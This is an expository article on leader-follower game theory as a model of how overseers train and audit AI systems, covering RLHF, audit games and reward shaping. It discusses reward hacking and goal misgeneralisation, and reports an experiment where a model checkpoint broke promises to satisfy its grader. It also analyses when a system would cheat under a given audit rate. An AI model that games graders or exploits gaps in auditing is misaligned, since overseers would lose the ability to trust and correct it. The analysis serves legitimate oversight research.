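# Leader-follower learning as a model of how overseers train AI systems

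## Leader-follower games and the training of AI systems

A leader-follower game is a mathematical model in which one party, the leader, commits to a strategy, and a second party, the follower, sees it and responds. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rivals set theirs.

Machine learning researchers have since used the same model to describe how people train AI systems. Developers fix a way of scoring a system's outputs, and an optimisation procedure then alters the system until it scores well. The resulting system may behave as the developers intended, or it may score well while doing something else. The model is useful here only if it helps to distinguish these cases, and how well it does so is an open question.

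### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In mathematics, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that depends on everyone's actions and that the player wants to be large. A strategy can be a single action or a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy, whose payoff is the average over the draws. Matching pennies shows why players need mixed strategies. Two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. If both toss fair coins to choose a side, neither can improve their average payoff by changing strategy.

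A player's best response is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts these ideas in machine-learning terms. When everyone else's strategy is fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary optimisation problem for a single learner. Training a model against a fixed score is a problem of this kind.

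Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same moment. A leader is in a different position, because the follower's choice depends on the leader's own, and the leader can work out how. Its problem is

$$\max_{x}\; u_L\bigl(x,\,y^*(x)\bigr)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y^*(x)\in\arg\max_{y}\,u_F(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the leader's strategy, $y$ is the follower's, and $u_L$ and $u_F$ are their payoffs. The set $\arg\max_y u_F(x,y)$ contains the follower's best responses to $x$, and $y^*(x)$ is the one the follower plays. This is a bilevel programme, because one optimisation problem contains the solution to another. The leader's best $x$ and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff there is the Stackelberg value.

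In a simple version of von Stackelberg's market, two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If the leader makes $x$ units and the follower makes $y$, the follower earns $y(12-x-y)$, which is largest at $y^*(x)=(12-x)/2$. Putting that response into the leader's profit gives $x(12-x)/2$, which is largest at $x=6$. The follower then makes 3 units, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. If the firms chose simultaneously, each would make 4 units and earn 16 at the Nash equilibrium, so the leader earns 2 more by committing first.

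If the leader could revise its plan after the follower had settled on 3 units, it would switch from 6 units to its best response of 4.5 and earn 20.25. The Stackelberg outcome depends on the leader being unable to do this, and on the follower knowing that it can't.

The follower may have several best responses that are equally good for itself but very unequal for the leader. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, from a weak one, in which it breaks them against the leader. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) work with costs instead of payoffs, and they rank the leader's strategies by whichever tied response is worst for the leader.

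### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system chooses an output using a rule called its policy, and the output receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. For a language model, the policy is the model itself.

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit one to people's judgements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. These usually start from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

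The first step is to collect judgements. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one.

In the second step the developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ a score $r(q,a)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

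$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(r(q,b)-r(q,a)\bigr)}.$$

The judge picks $a$ half the time if the scores are equal and about 73% of the time if $a$ scores one point higher. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The third step optimises the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write its objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

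$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(q,a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)}\right].$$

The averages are over prompts and the policy $\pi$'s answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$, which sets how large the penalty is for a given shift. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model does, the penalty for that answer is $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 in their experiments, so the penalty for a tenfold shift was only 0.00023 of a reward point.

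The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers from an earlier policy. The further the current policy moves from that one, the less the reward model's scores are based on answers that judges have seen. Many developers therefore repeat the process, gathering new judgements on the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Wolf and colleagues simulated this with a larger reward model in place of the human judges. The policy's overfitting to the reward shrank with each round, but some remained after four rounds. Repetition also changes the structure of the problem, because the policy's answers now determine what the next reward model learns from.

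Developers use both human preferences and automatic graders, such as test suites for code, as sources of reward. The term "evaluator" covers any component that scores or checks the policy's outputs, and most of what follows applies to every kind.

### The overseer as leader and the policy as follower

In the simplest mapping, the overseer is the leader and the policy is the follower. The overseer consists of the people and evaluation systems that judge the AI system's behaviour and so shape its training, and it moves by fixing a reward. Garrido-Merchán assigns the roles this way. The leader is the designer who selects the reward model and $\beta$, and the follower's best response is the policy that maximises $J$.

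| | Overseer (leader) | Policy (follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Fixes the reward model and $\beta$ | Shifts its output probabilities under training |
| Observes | Samples of behaviour, so far as judges can check them | Rewards for its own sampled outputs |
| Payoff | The worth of the resulting behaviour to the overseer | Average reward minus the KL penalty |

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, turned this into an explicit bilevel programme:

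$$\max_{\nu}\;G\bigl(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)\bigr)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{total reward under } r_\nu\bigr].$$

The designer chooses the reward parameters $\nu$, training finds the policy parameters $\theta^*(\nu)$ that perform best under that reward, and $G$ evaluates the resulting policy. Chakraborty and colleagues object that the ordinary pipeline fits its reward model as though the comparison data were fixed, even though they come from a policy trained on an earlier version of the reward. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) also treats Stackelberg games and RLHF as two cases of one bilevel problem.

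When *PARL* specialises $G$ to human feedback, $G$ measures how well the reward model predicts people's comparisons. So even the leader's payoff, once written down, is a stand-in for what people want.

Training also differs from the game in other ways. The follower in a textbook game observes the leader's strategy, whereas a policy in training normally can't observe how the reward model works. The policy produces samples, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to make small changes to the policy's parameters. Training also doesn't produce an exact best response. Wolf and colleagues, for example, stopped after 6,000 optimisation steps in each round.

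The analogy may be weaker for the leader than for the follower. A Stackelberg leader works out how the follower will respond before committing to a move. An overseer who sets a reward, observes the system's behavior and then revises the reward has moved first without predicting the response.

Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles, making the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, because the reward model adapts to the policy's outputs in repeated training. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys other methods that do the same. The right choice of leader depends largely on how fast each side adapts.

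### What the overseer wants, what the reward measures, what the system pursues

People discussing training often confuse three things: what the overseer wants, what the reward measures, and what the trained system has come to pursue. The overseer might want correct answers, while the reward might measure whether a judge with two minutes to spare believes the answer is correct. What the system pursues can be seen only when circumstances change.

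The reward can differ from what the overseer wants even when the optimisation works correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward, based on feedback on answers, was a poor proxy for correctness. The feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right.

A system can also learn the wrong thing from a sound reward. In another experiment in the same report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, collecting the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives this name to cases in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal although the designers specified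 the task correctly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had earlier distinguished outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective, from inner alignment, which means closing the gap between that objective and the one a learned system itself optimises.

The bilevel programme represents the first gap as the difference between $u_L$ and $u_F$. It does not represent the second, because it defines the follower's payoff as the reward and does not cover inputs that never came up in training.

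When an overseer sets or updates a reward and a policy adapts to it, there are two possible outcomes. One is exploitation, where the policy raises the measured reward in ways that don't help achieve what the overseer wanted, or that damage it. The other is convergence to the intended behaviour, where a policy that earns a high reward also does what the overseer wanted. The main question is whether knowing who commits, what each side can observe and how quickly each adapts helps predict which outcome will occur.

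### What the word "follower" implies

A policy is a follower if training moves it towards outputs that score well under the current reward. It does not need interests of its own, as a follower firm in economics has, nor does it need to study its reward and scheme to get more of it. A set of habits as mechanical as a thermostat can fit the definition.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The essay is about highly capable agents, but in its main example a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent acquires habits concerned with rubbish and bins, but this does not in itself give it a desire for reward, and Turner thought such a desire was unlikely to become a trained system's main motive. Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial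 conditions in ways the essay had not analysed. This is a serious gap, because a language model has been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins.

A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is more agnostic. Reinforcement learning selects on behaviour, and very different motivations can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, pursue it as a means to some long-term aim, or have a collection of narrow drives that together cover the training tasks. The essay uses "motivation" only as a description that helps predict a model's decisions, and makes no claim about the mechanism behind them.

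A model that tracks its grader and a model that tracks its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

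The test used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint thus followed the grader's preferences over the leadership's, and more reinforcement learning had strengthened this tendency. The lack of safety training limits what the result implies about released models, but it is still good evidence that a follower can come to act on beliefs about its evaluator, although the definition of a follower does not require this.

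The problem of ties also arises here, because a model that tracks the grader and a model that does what its developers intend can both be best responses to the same reward. They tie on every input where the grader and developers agree. Chakraborty and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases with a single optimal policy, which is reasonable for proving theorems but rules out such ties. The strong Stackelberg convention allows ties but assumes the follower breaks them in the leader's favor, and an overseer has no particular reason to expect that from gradient descent. The usual remedy is to train on inputs where the wanted and unwanted policies behave differently. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work against a model that tracks its grader, since such a model will also score well on the new inputs if it anticipates the grader correctly.

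## What an overseer gains by committing first

Committing first can benefit a player, even though it means giving up the chance to adapt. In von Stackelberg's market, the leader profited because its rival couldn't change the leader's output and so produced less. An overseer who fixes a reward or an audit rate before training begins may benefit in the same way.

### An audit game

Suppose an AI system can do a task honestly or cheat on it, and the overseer can audit the result or accept it without an audit. The system's payoff is 0 if it complies, 1 if it cheats and isn't audited, and −4 if it cheats and is audited. An audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and unaudited cheating lowers it by 10. Audits always catch cheating in time to prevent the damage. Each cell below gives the overseer's payoff and then the system's.

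| | System complies | System cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Overseer doesn't audit | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of definite choices is stable. An overseer that expects compliance saves 1 by not auditing, but without audits the system gains by cheating, which makes audits worthwhile again. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes with probabilities that make the other's two actions equally good.

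When the overseer audits with probability $p$, cheating earns the system $(1-p)-4p=1-5p$ on average. Complying earns it 0, so the two are equal at $p=0.2$. When the system cheats with probability $c$, the overseer loses $10c$ on average if it skips the audit and always loses 1 if it audits, so the two are equal at $c=0.1$. The overseer's payoff is then −1. Audits account for 0.2 of that loss, and damage from unaudited cheating accounts for the other 0.8 ($0.1\times0.8\times10$).

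If the overseer publicly commits to auditing with probability 0.2, the system is still indifferent between complying and cheating. The overseer's payoff is −0.2 if the system complies and −8.2 if it cheats. Raising the audit probability to 0.21 makes complying the system's only best response, because cheating then earns it −0.05 on average. The overseer's payoff is then −0.21. It audits almost exactly as often as before, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the system no longer cheating.

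The overseer has to commit to a lottery to get this gain. If it could commit only to a single action, it would do best to audit every time, for a payoff of −1, which is no better than the Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a starker example, in which one of the leader's two actions gives it a payoff 1 higher than the other whatever the follower does. Under simultaneous choice, the leader always plays that action and gets 2. If it instead commits to playing the lower-payoff action half the time, the follower becomes willing to switch, and the leader can get 3.5.

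### Ties and jumps

In the audit game the overseer's payoff from committing to $p$ is

$$u_L(p)=\begin{cases}-10+9p & \text{if } p<0.2\quad\text{(the system cheats)}\\[2pt] -p & \text{if } p>0.2\quad\text{(the system complies).}\end{cases}$$

At exactly 0.2 it depends on how the system breaks the tie, and the strong and weak versions of Stackelberg equilibrium settle this in opposite ways. Writing $BR(x)$ for the set of the follower's best responses to $x$, the leader solves

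$$\text{strong: }\max_x\max_{y\in BR(x)}u_L(x,y)\qquad\qquad\text{weak: }\max_x\min_{y\in BR(x)}u_L(x,y).$$

In the strong version, the system complies when indifferent, so the overseer audits with probability 0.2 and gets a payoff of −0.2. In the weak version, the system cheats when indifferent, so the overseer has to audit slightly more often to make it comply. Any rate above 0.2 can be improved by moving closer to 0.2, so there is no best rate and therefore no weak equilibrium, but the overseer can get as close to −0.2 as it likes.

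The choice of convention therefore matters little to an overseer that can add a small margin, but the jump in payoff at the threshold matters much more. Cutting the audit rate from 0.21 to 0.19 saves 0.02 in audits but lowers the overseer's payoff from −0.21 to −8.29. Because auditing slightly too little does far more harm than auditing slightly too much, an overseer with any doubt about where the threshold lies should stay well above it. Garrido-Merchán points out that the leader's optimum in such games is exactly at the tie, which also makes it hard for numerical methods to find reliably.

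### How general the advantage is

The audit game illustrates a theorem that von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

If the leader commits to $x$ from any Nash equilibrium $(x,y)$, then $y$ is a best response, so a follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour will play $y$ or something the leader likes even better. The leader can therefore always secure its Nash payoff, and some other commitment may give it more. If ties go against the leader, it can usually break them by shifting its commitment slightly, as the overseer did by moving from 0.2 to 0.21. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which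 shrinks to a single number in generic games, meaning games whose payoffs contain no special coincidences.

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, where a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own action, and neither gains by disobeying. The follower can infer from its recommendation how likely each of the leader's actions is, and obeying is a best response to those probabilities. The leader can find the follower recommendation that comes with the leader's highest average payoff and commit to playing its own actions with the corresponding probabilities. It then does at least as well as it did on average under the mediator.

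Committing to a single action does not carry this guarantee. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads and sticks to it loses every time. The theorem also covers only two players, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. This limits how well the theorem applies to training set-ups in which several policies learn together.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, commitment adds nothing. The follower's best response is then whatever hurts the leader most, so the leader's problem becomes

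$$\max_x\min_y u_L(x,y).$$

In a zero-sum game, a leader that commits to its best mixed strategy earns the same payoff as in every Nash equilibrium, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In matching pennies, for example, committing to a fair coin toss earns the same average payoff as tossing the coin in secret. How the follower breaks ties doesn't matter, since responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. An overseer gains from leading only when it prefers some outcome that leaves the follower little or no worse off. In the audit game that outcome is compliance, which gives the system 0, the same payoff as in the Nash equilibrium.

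### A frozen reward model and a promise

Once the system complies, each audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. An overseer that had committed to auditing each task with probability 0.2 would gain an average of 0.2 per task by quietly stopping, and a system that expected this would cheat. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that a useful commitment must be irreversible and reliably communicated to the other side.

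Garrido-Merchán identifies frozen weights and an unchangeable reward model as machine learning's versions of a credible commitment. During a training run, a frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score even if the overseer's wishes change. A random audit written into the training code works in much the same way. But the commitment ends with the run, and in repeated RLHF the developers replace the reward model every round. Garrido-Merchán says that a leader that can be retrained is not committed, and lists the credibility of learned systems as an open problem in the field. Economists have studied how contracts and reputations make promises believable, but nobody has worked out the equivalents for a leader that is itself a learning algorithm.

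A promise to keep auditing after deployment is a weaker commitment than freezing a reward model, though how much this matters depends on the follower. A policy whose parameters no longer change can respond to the end of audits only if it detects the change from its inputs or already expected it. The late o3 checkpoint tested by Højmark and colleagues changed its behaviour according to documents about its grader, so beliefs about oversight can affect how at least some models behave. If an overseer has a record of dropping audits, such a model may act on the expectation that they will stop, and freezing a reward model won't prevent this.

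Commitment can also be partial. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) studied leaders who can bind themselves to a range of actions and choose within it later. When the ranges are intervals that divide up the leader's possible actions, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. In the audit game, committing to a minimum rate is enough, because the overseer is only tempted to audit less. An overseer bound to audit at least 21% of tasks will audit exactly 21% and get the same payoff, −0.21, as if it had fixed the rate.

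### Noise in what the follower sees

A commitment changes the follower's behaviour only if the follower can observe it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Huck and Müller tested this with a game like Bagwell's own example. The leader chooses S, its Stackelberg action, or C, the action it would take under simultaneous choice. The follower sees a signal of that choice, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and then picks S or C itself. The payoffs, in Deutschmarks with the leader's first, were:

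| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. With a perfect signal, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80. Suppose instead that the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the follower is certain that the leader plays S. If the signal indicates C, the follower will treat it as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C while the follower still plays S, and earn 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, both play C and the leader earns 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

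Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. The noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. With these payoffs, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower plays S whenever the signal indicates S, and after a signal of C it plays S with probability

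$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower can no longer dismiss a signal of C, which is now equally likely to be true or false. The follower therefore punishes C often enough to remove the leader's incentive to play it more. The leader earns about 4.78 in this equilibrium at 1% noise and 4.60 at 10% noise, so it keeps most of its advantage.

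Huck and Müller's results favour this reply. At 1% noise, 13 of the 20 students in the leader's role played S in the first round, and 19 did in the fifth. At 10% noise, 7 of 20 played S in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a further ten-round session at 10% noise, 9 of 11 leaders were playing S by the end. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, and leaders learned that they did. In the noisy games, followers played C after only 16 of 212 signals of S.

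In theoretical work on learning, however, Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under many learning and evolutionary rules and found that under almost all of them, play could end at the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in generic games with any number of players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise, but their theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium a learning process will reach.

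A cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader's action at all. A follower who is confident of what the leader has done won't bear the cost of checking, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep its commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value when players are boundedly rational, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one.

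Ordinary training probably avoids the worst of this. A policy receives its rewards automatically and doesn't reason about which signals to dismiss. If the training code audits 21% of outputs, the penalties shift the policy whether or not it represents the audit rate. Bagwell's argument requires a follower with expectations firm enough to override its evidence. It would apply more directly to a capable model that had formed a view of its overseers before training began and kept it despite contrary rewards.

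In the audit game, the overseer's best rate is 0.2 whether or not the system observes it, though the payoff differs. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies similar relations between leading and simultaneous play in security games, where a defender protects targets against an attacker, and notes that they don't hold for leader-follower games in general. Where they do hold, an overseer can decide how much to audit without knowing whether the system observes the rate.

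### Predicting the response

To set the audit rate, the overseer must know how much the system gains from cheating. If the system gains $g$ from unaudited cheating and loses 4 when caught, the threshold is $g/(g+4)$. Suppose the overseer thinks $g$ is 1 and audits 21% of tasks, but $g$ is really 1.5. The threshold is then about 0.27, so the system cheats and the overseer gets −8.11.

An overseer in AI training commits to a reward that sets the follower's payoffs, so it knows more about them than a firm knows about its rival's costs. The overseer chose the penalty of 4, but the gain from cheating is harder to know because it depends on how much extra reward the system can get from shortcuts the overseer may not have thought of. If training has produced a system that pursues something other than its reward, as with the agent that went to the coin's old location, the reward doesn't reliably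 predict how the system will behave in new circumstances. A follower may also gain by pretending to have different payoffs when the leader is trying to learn them.

Even with the payoffs known, a trained policy may not respond as sharply as the theory assumes. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective $J$ from RLHF is

$$\pi(a\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)\,\exp\bigl(r(q,a)/\beta\bigr),$$

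where $\propto$ means "in proportion to". This policy makes higher-scoring answers more likely without switching to them entirely. Suppose the reference model cheats half the time, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the overseer audits 21% of tasks. Cheating has an average reward of −0.05, so the policy still cheats with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 38%. The overseer's payoff is −3.19, which is worse than in the Nash equilibrium of the original game. At an audit rate of 32% the policy cheats about 0.25% of the time, and the overseer gets −0.34. Commitment still pays handsomely, but only with a margin much wider than 0.01. With a $\beta$ as small as the 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the jump would be almost as sharp as in the textbook game.

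The policy also has to learn the average payoff from cheating through samples. At a 21% audit rate, cheating usually earns 1 and occasionally loses 4, for an average loss of 0.05. The policy would need to cheat about 6,600 times before that average was two standard errors from zero. At a 40% rate, 24 times would be enough. A policy that trains briefly or rarely tries cheating may never get a clear enough signal to respond to the rate the overseer chose.

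### Security games as a way to allocate audits

Overseers usually have more than one kind of task to audit, and too few auditors. Stackelberg security games model this situation. A defender commits to a randomised plan for covering a set of targets with limited resources, and an attacker observes the plan and strikes where it gains most. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these games for AI oversight, citing the games' record in scheduling patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and for the US Federal Air Marshal Service.

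Suppose an overseer can check one domain a day, and a missed failure causes a loss of 10 in medicine and 4 in coding. If the overseer always checks medicine, an attacker can target coding and cause a loss of 4 every time. If the overseer picks medicine at random with probability 5/7, and coding otherwise, the expected loss is about 2.86 whichever domain the attacker targets. This gain comes from being unpredictable. If the attacker's gain equals the overseer's loss, the game is zero-sum, and announcing the probabilities brings no further benefit.

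Kim and colleagues suggest three uses. An overseer could audit the human feedback used in training, where a few corrupt annotators can shift a model's behaviour. It could also divide reviewers among domains before a model's release, or decide which of several models to trust with which tasks. The attacker in each case is a malicious person or a stand-in for the worst case, not the policy being trained. Kim and colleagues deliberately avoid attributing agency to the AI model. Their proposal is therefore more useful for deciding how an overseer should spread its attention than for predicting whether training will produce a system that cheats.

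The paper concedes that attackers won't fully observe an audit policy, but defends assuming full observation as conservative, since a policy that withstands partial leaks should also do well in milder conditions. This defense is sensible when an attacker uses what it learns to avoid the auditors, but less convincing for deterrence. In the audit game, the overseer benefits from being observed. If the system doesn't notice the audits, the overseer may spend resources on them and still be cheated.

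The paper contains no experiments. The patrol schedules are evidence that the methods can run at scale in physical security, where the targets are few and well defined. AI tasks are open-ended, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that overseers would have to estimate the payoffs from noisy data on how much harm each corrupted label or missed failure causes. They call for testbeds. In the audit game, a modest error about the system's payoffs changed the result from −0.21 to −8.11, so such tests should measure how badly an allocation performs when its payoff estimates are wrong.

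## Choosing a reward for a system that will optimise it

An audit rate is a single number, but a reward model sets a payoff for every answer the policy might give. Rewarding each answer by its value to the overseer is the obvious choice, but whether it is the best one depends on the purpose of the KL penalty and on how accurately the overseer can judge that value.

### The policy's best response

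As in the audit example, the policy's best response $\pi_r$ to a reward $r$ multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing by the total of these products,

$$Z_r(q)=\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)\,\exp\bigl(r(q,a)/\beta\bigr),$$

makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why no other policy does as well, take a single prompt and rewrite the training objective $J$ in terms of $\pi_r$:

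$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z_r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$. The best response is therefore unique, so the overseer needn't worry about how the follower breaks ties on prompts that training covers.

Only differences between rewards affect the policy, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes nothing. If one answer scores $d$ points more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a lead of three points multiplies them by 20.

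### Why the true utility may not be the best reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers to a political question. The base model, which serves as the reference, gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one, and $\beta$ is 1.

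If the overseer uses these utilities as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. If the overseer instead sets rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and expected utility to 1.69.

Exaggerating the reward gap helps because the two players have different payoffs. The policy's payoff includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, while the leader's payoff in this game depends only on the user's utility. The policy therefore stops short of where the leader wants it, and a larger reward gap pushes it further.

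The argument would fail if the overseer cared about staying close to the base model as much as the penalty implies. Its payoff would then be utility minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is what the policy maximises when its reward is the true utility. In the example, the divergence is 0.07 with the true utilities and 1.00 with the exaggerated rewards, so this overseer's payoff would be 1.16 with the first and 0.69 with the second. Wang and colleagues leave divergence out of the leader's payoff and restrict the rewards instead.

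### The threshold theorem

Their leader can choose any reward between 0 and a maximum $B$. For each prompt, it solves

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_r}\bigl[u(a)\bigr]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le r(a)\le B,$$

where $u$ is the user's utility. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward is a threshold: 0 for every answer with utility below some level $m^*$, and $B$ for every answer above it. The level $m^*$ equals the expected utility that the policy achieves under that same reward.

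The proof rests on how expected utility changes with the reward for a single answer:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]=\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\beta}\Bigl(u(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]\Bigr).$$

Raising an answer's reward helps if the answer is better than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worse. So at the optimum, every better-than-average answer must have the maximum reward and every worse-than-average answer must have the minimum. An answer exactly at the average can have any reward.

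In the political example with $B=3$, the rewards of 0 and 3 produce an expected utility of 1.69. This is between the left-leaning answer's utility of 1 and the neutral answer's utility of 2, so these rewards satisfy the theorem's condition and are the best available.

With only two answers, a threshold looks the same as rewarding the favourite, but adding a third shows the difference. Suppose the base model gives a poor answer 70% of the time, a decent one 29% and an excellent one 1%, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. As before, $\beta$ is 1 and $B$ is 3.

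| Rewards for poor, decent, excellent | Resulting shares | Expected utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (true utilities) | 45%, 50%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 3 (excellent only) | 59%, 24%, 17% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0, 3, 3 (threshold) | 10%, 87%, 3% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0, 2.12, 4.24 (true utilities × 2.12) | 18%, 63%, 18% | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Rewarding only the excellent answer does slightly worse than using the true utilities, because the base model almost never gives that answer. The threshold reward does much better because it also favours the decent answer, which the base model already gives often.

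The last row breaks the limit of 3 by multiplying the true utilities by 2.12. This moves the policy exactly as far from the base model as the threshold reward does, but achieves higher true utility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that reweighting the base model by the true reward gives the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. An overseer who knows the true utility and wants to limit divergence should therefore use that utility as the reward and reduce $\beta$. The threshold reward is best when the limit is on the size of the rewards instead.

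### Finding the threshold

The threshold depends on the policy's expected utility, which in turn depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues solve for both at once using the function

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[w_m(a)\,(u(a)-m)\bigr],\qquad w_m(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u(a)<m\\ e^{B/\beta} & \text{if } u(a)\ge m.\end{cases}$$

$F(m)$ is positive when the utility achieved with threshold $m$ exceeds $m$, and negative when it is less than $m$. It falls steadily as $m$ rises, so it is zero at exactly one point, $m^*$. Bisection finds this point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the three-answer example, the search starts between 0 and 2. The first midpoint gives $F(1)=-0.50$, so $m^*$ is below 1, and the next gives $F(0.5)=2.86$, so $m^*$ is above 0.5. Further halving leads to 0.93.

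Nobody can average over every answer a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues draw 10 answers per prompt from the base model and use the sample average. Bisection then takes negligible time compared with scoring the answers. But 10 draws would miss the excellent answer in the example about 90% of the time.

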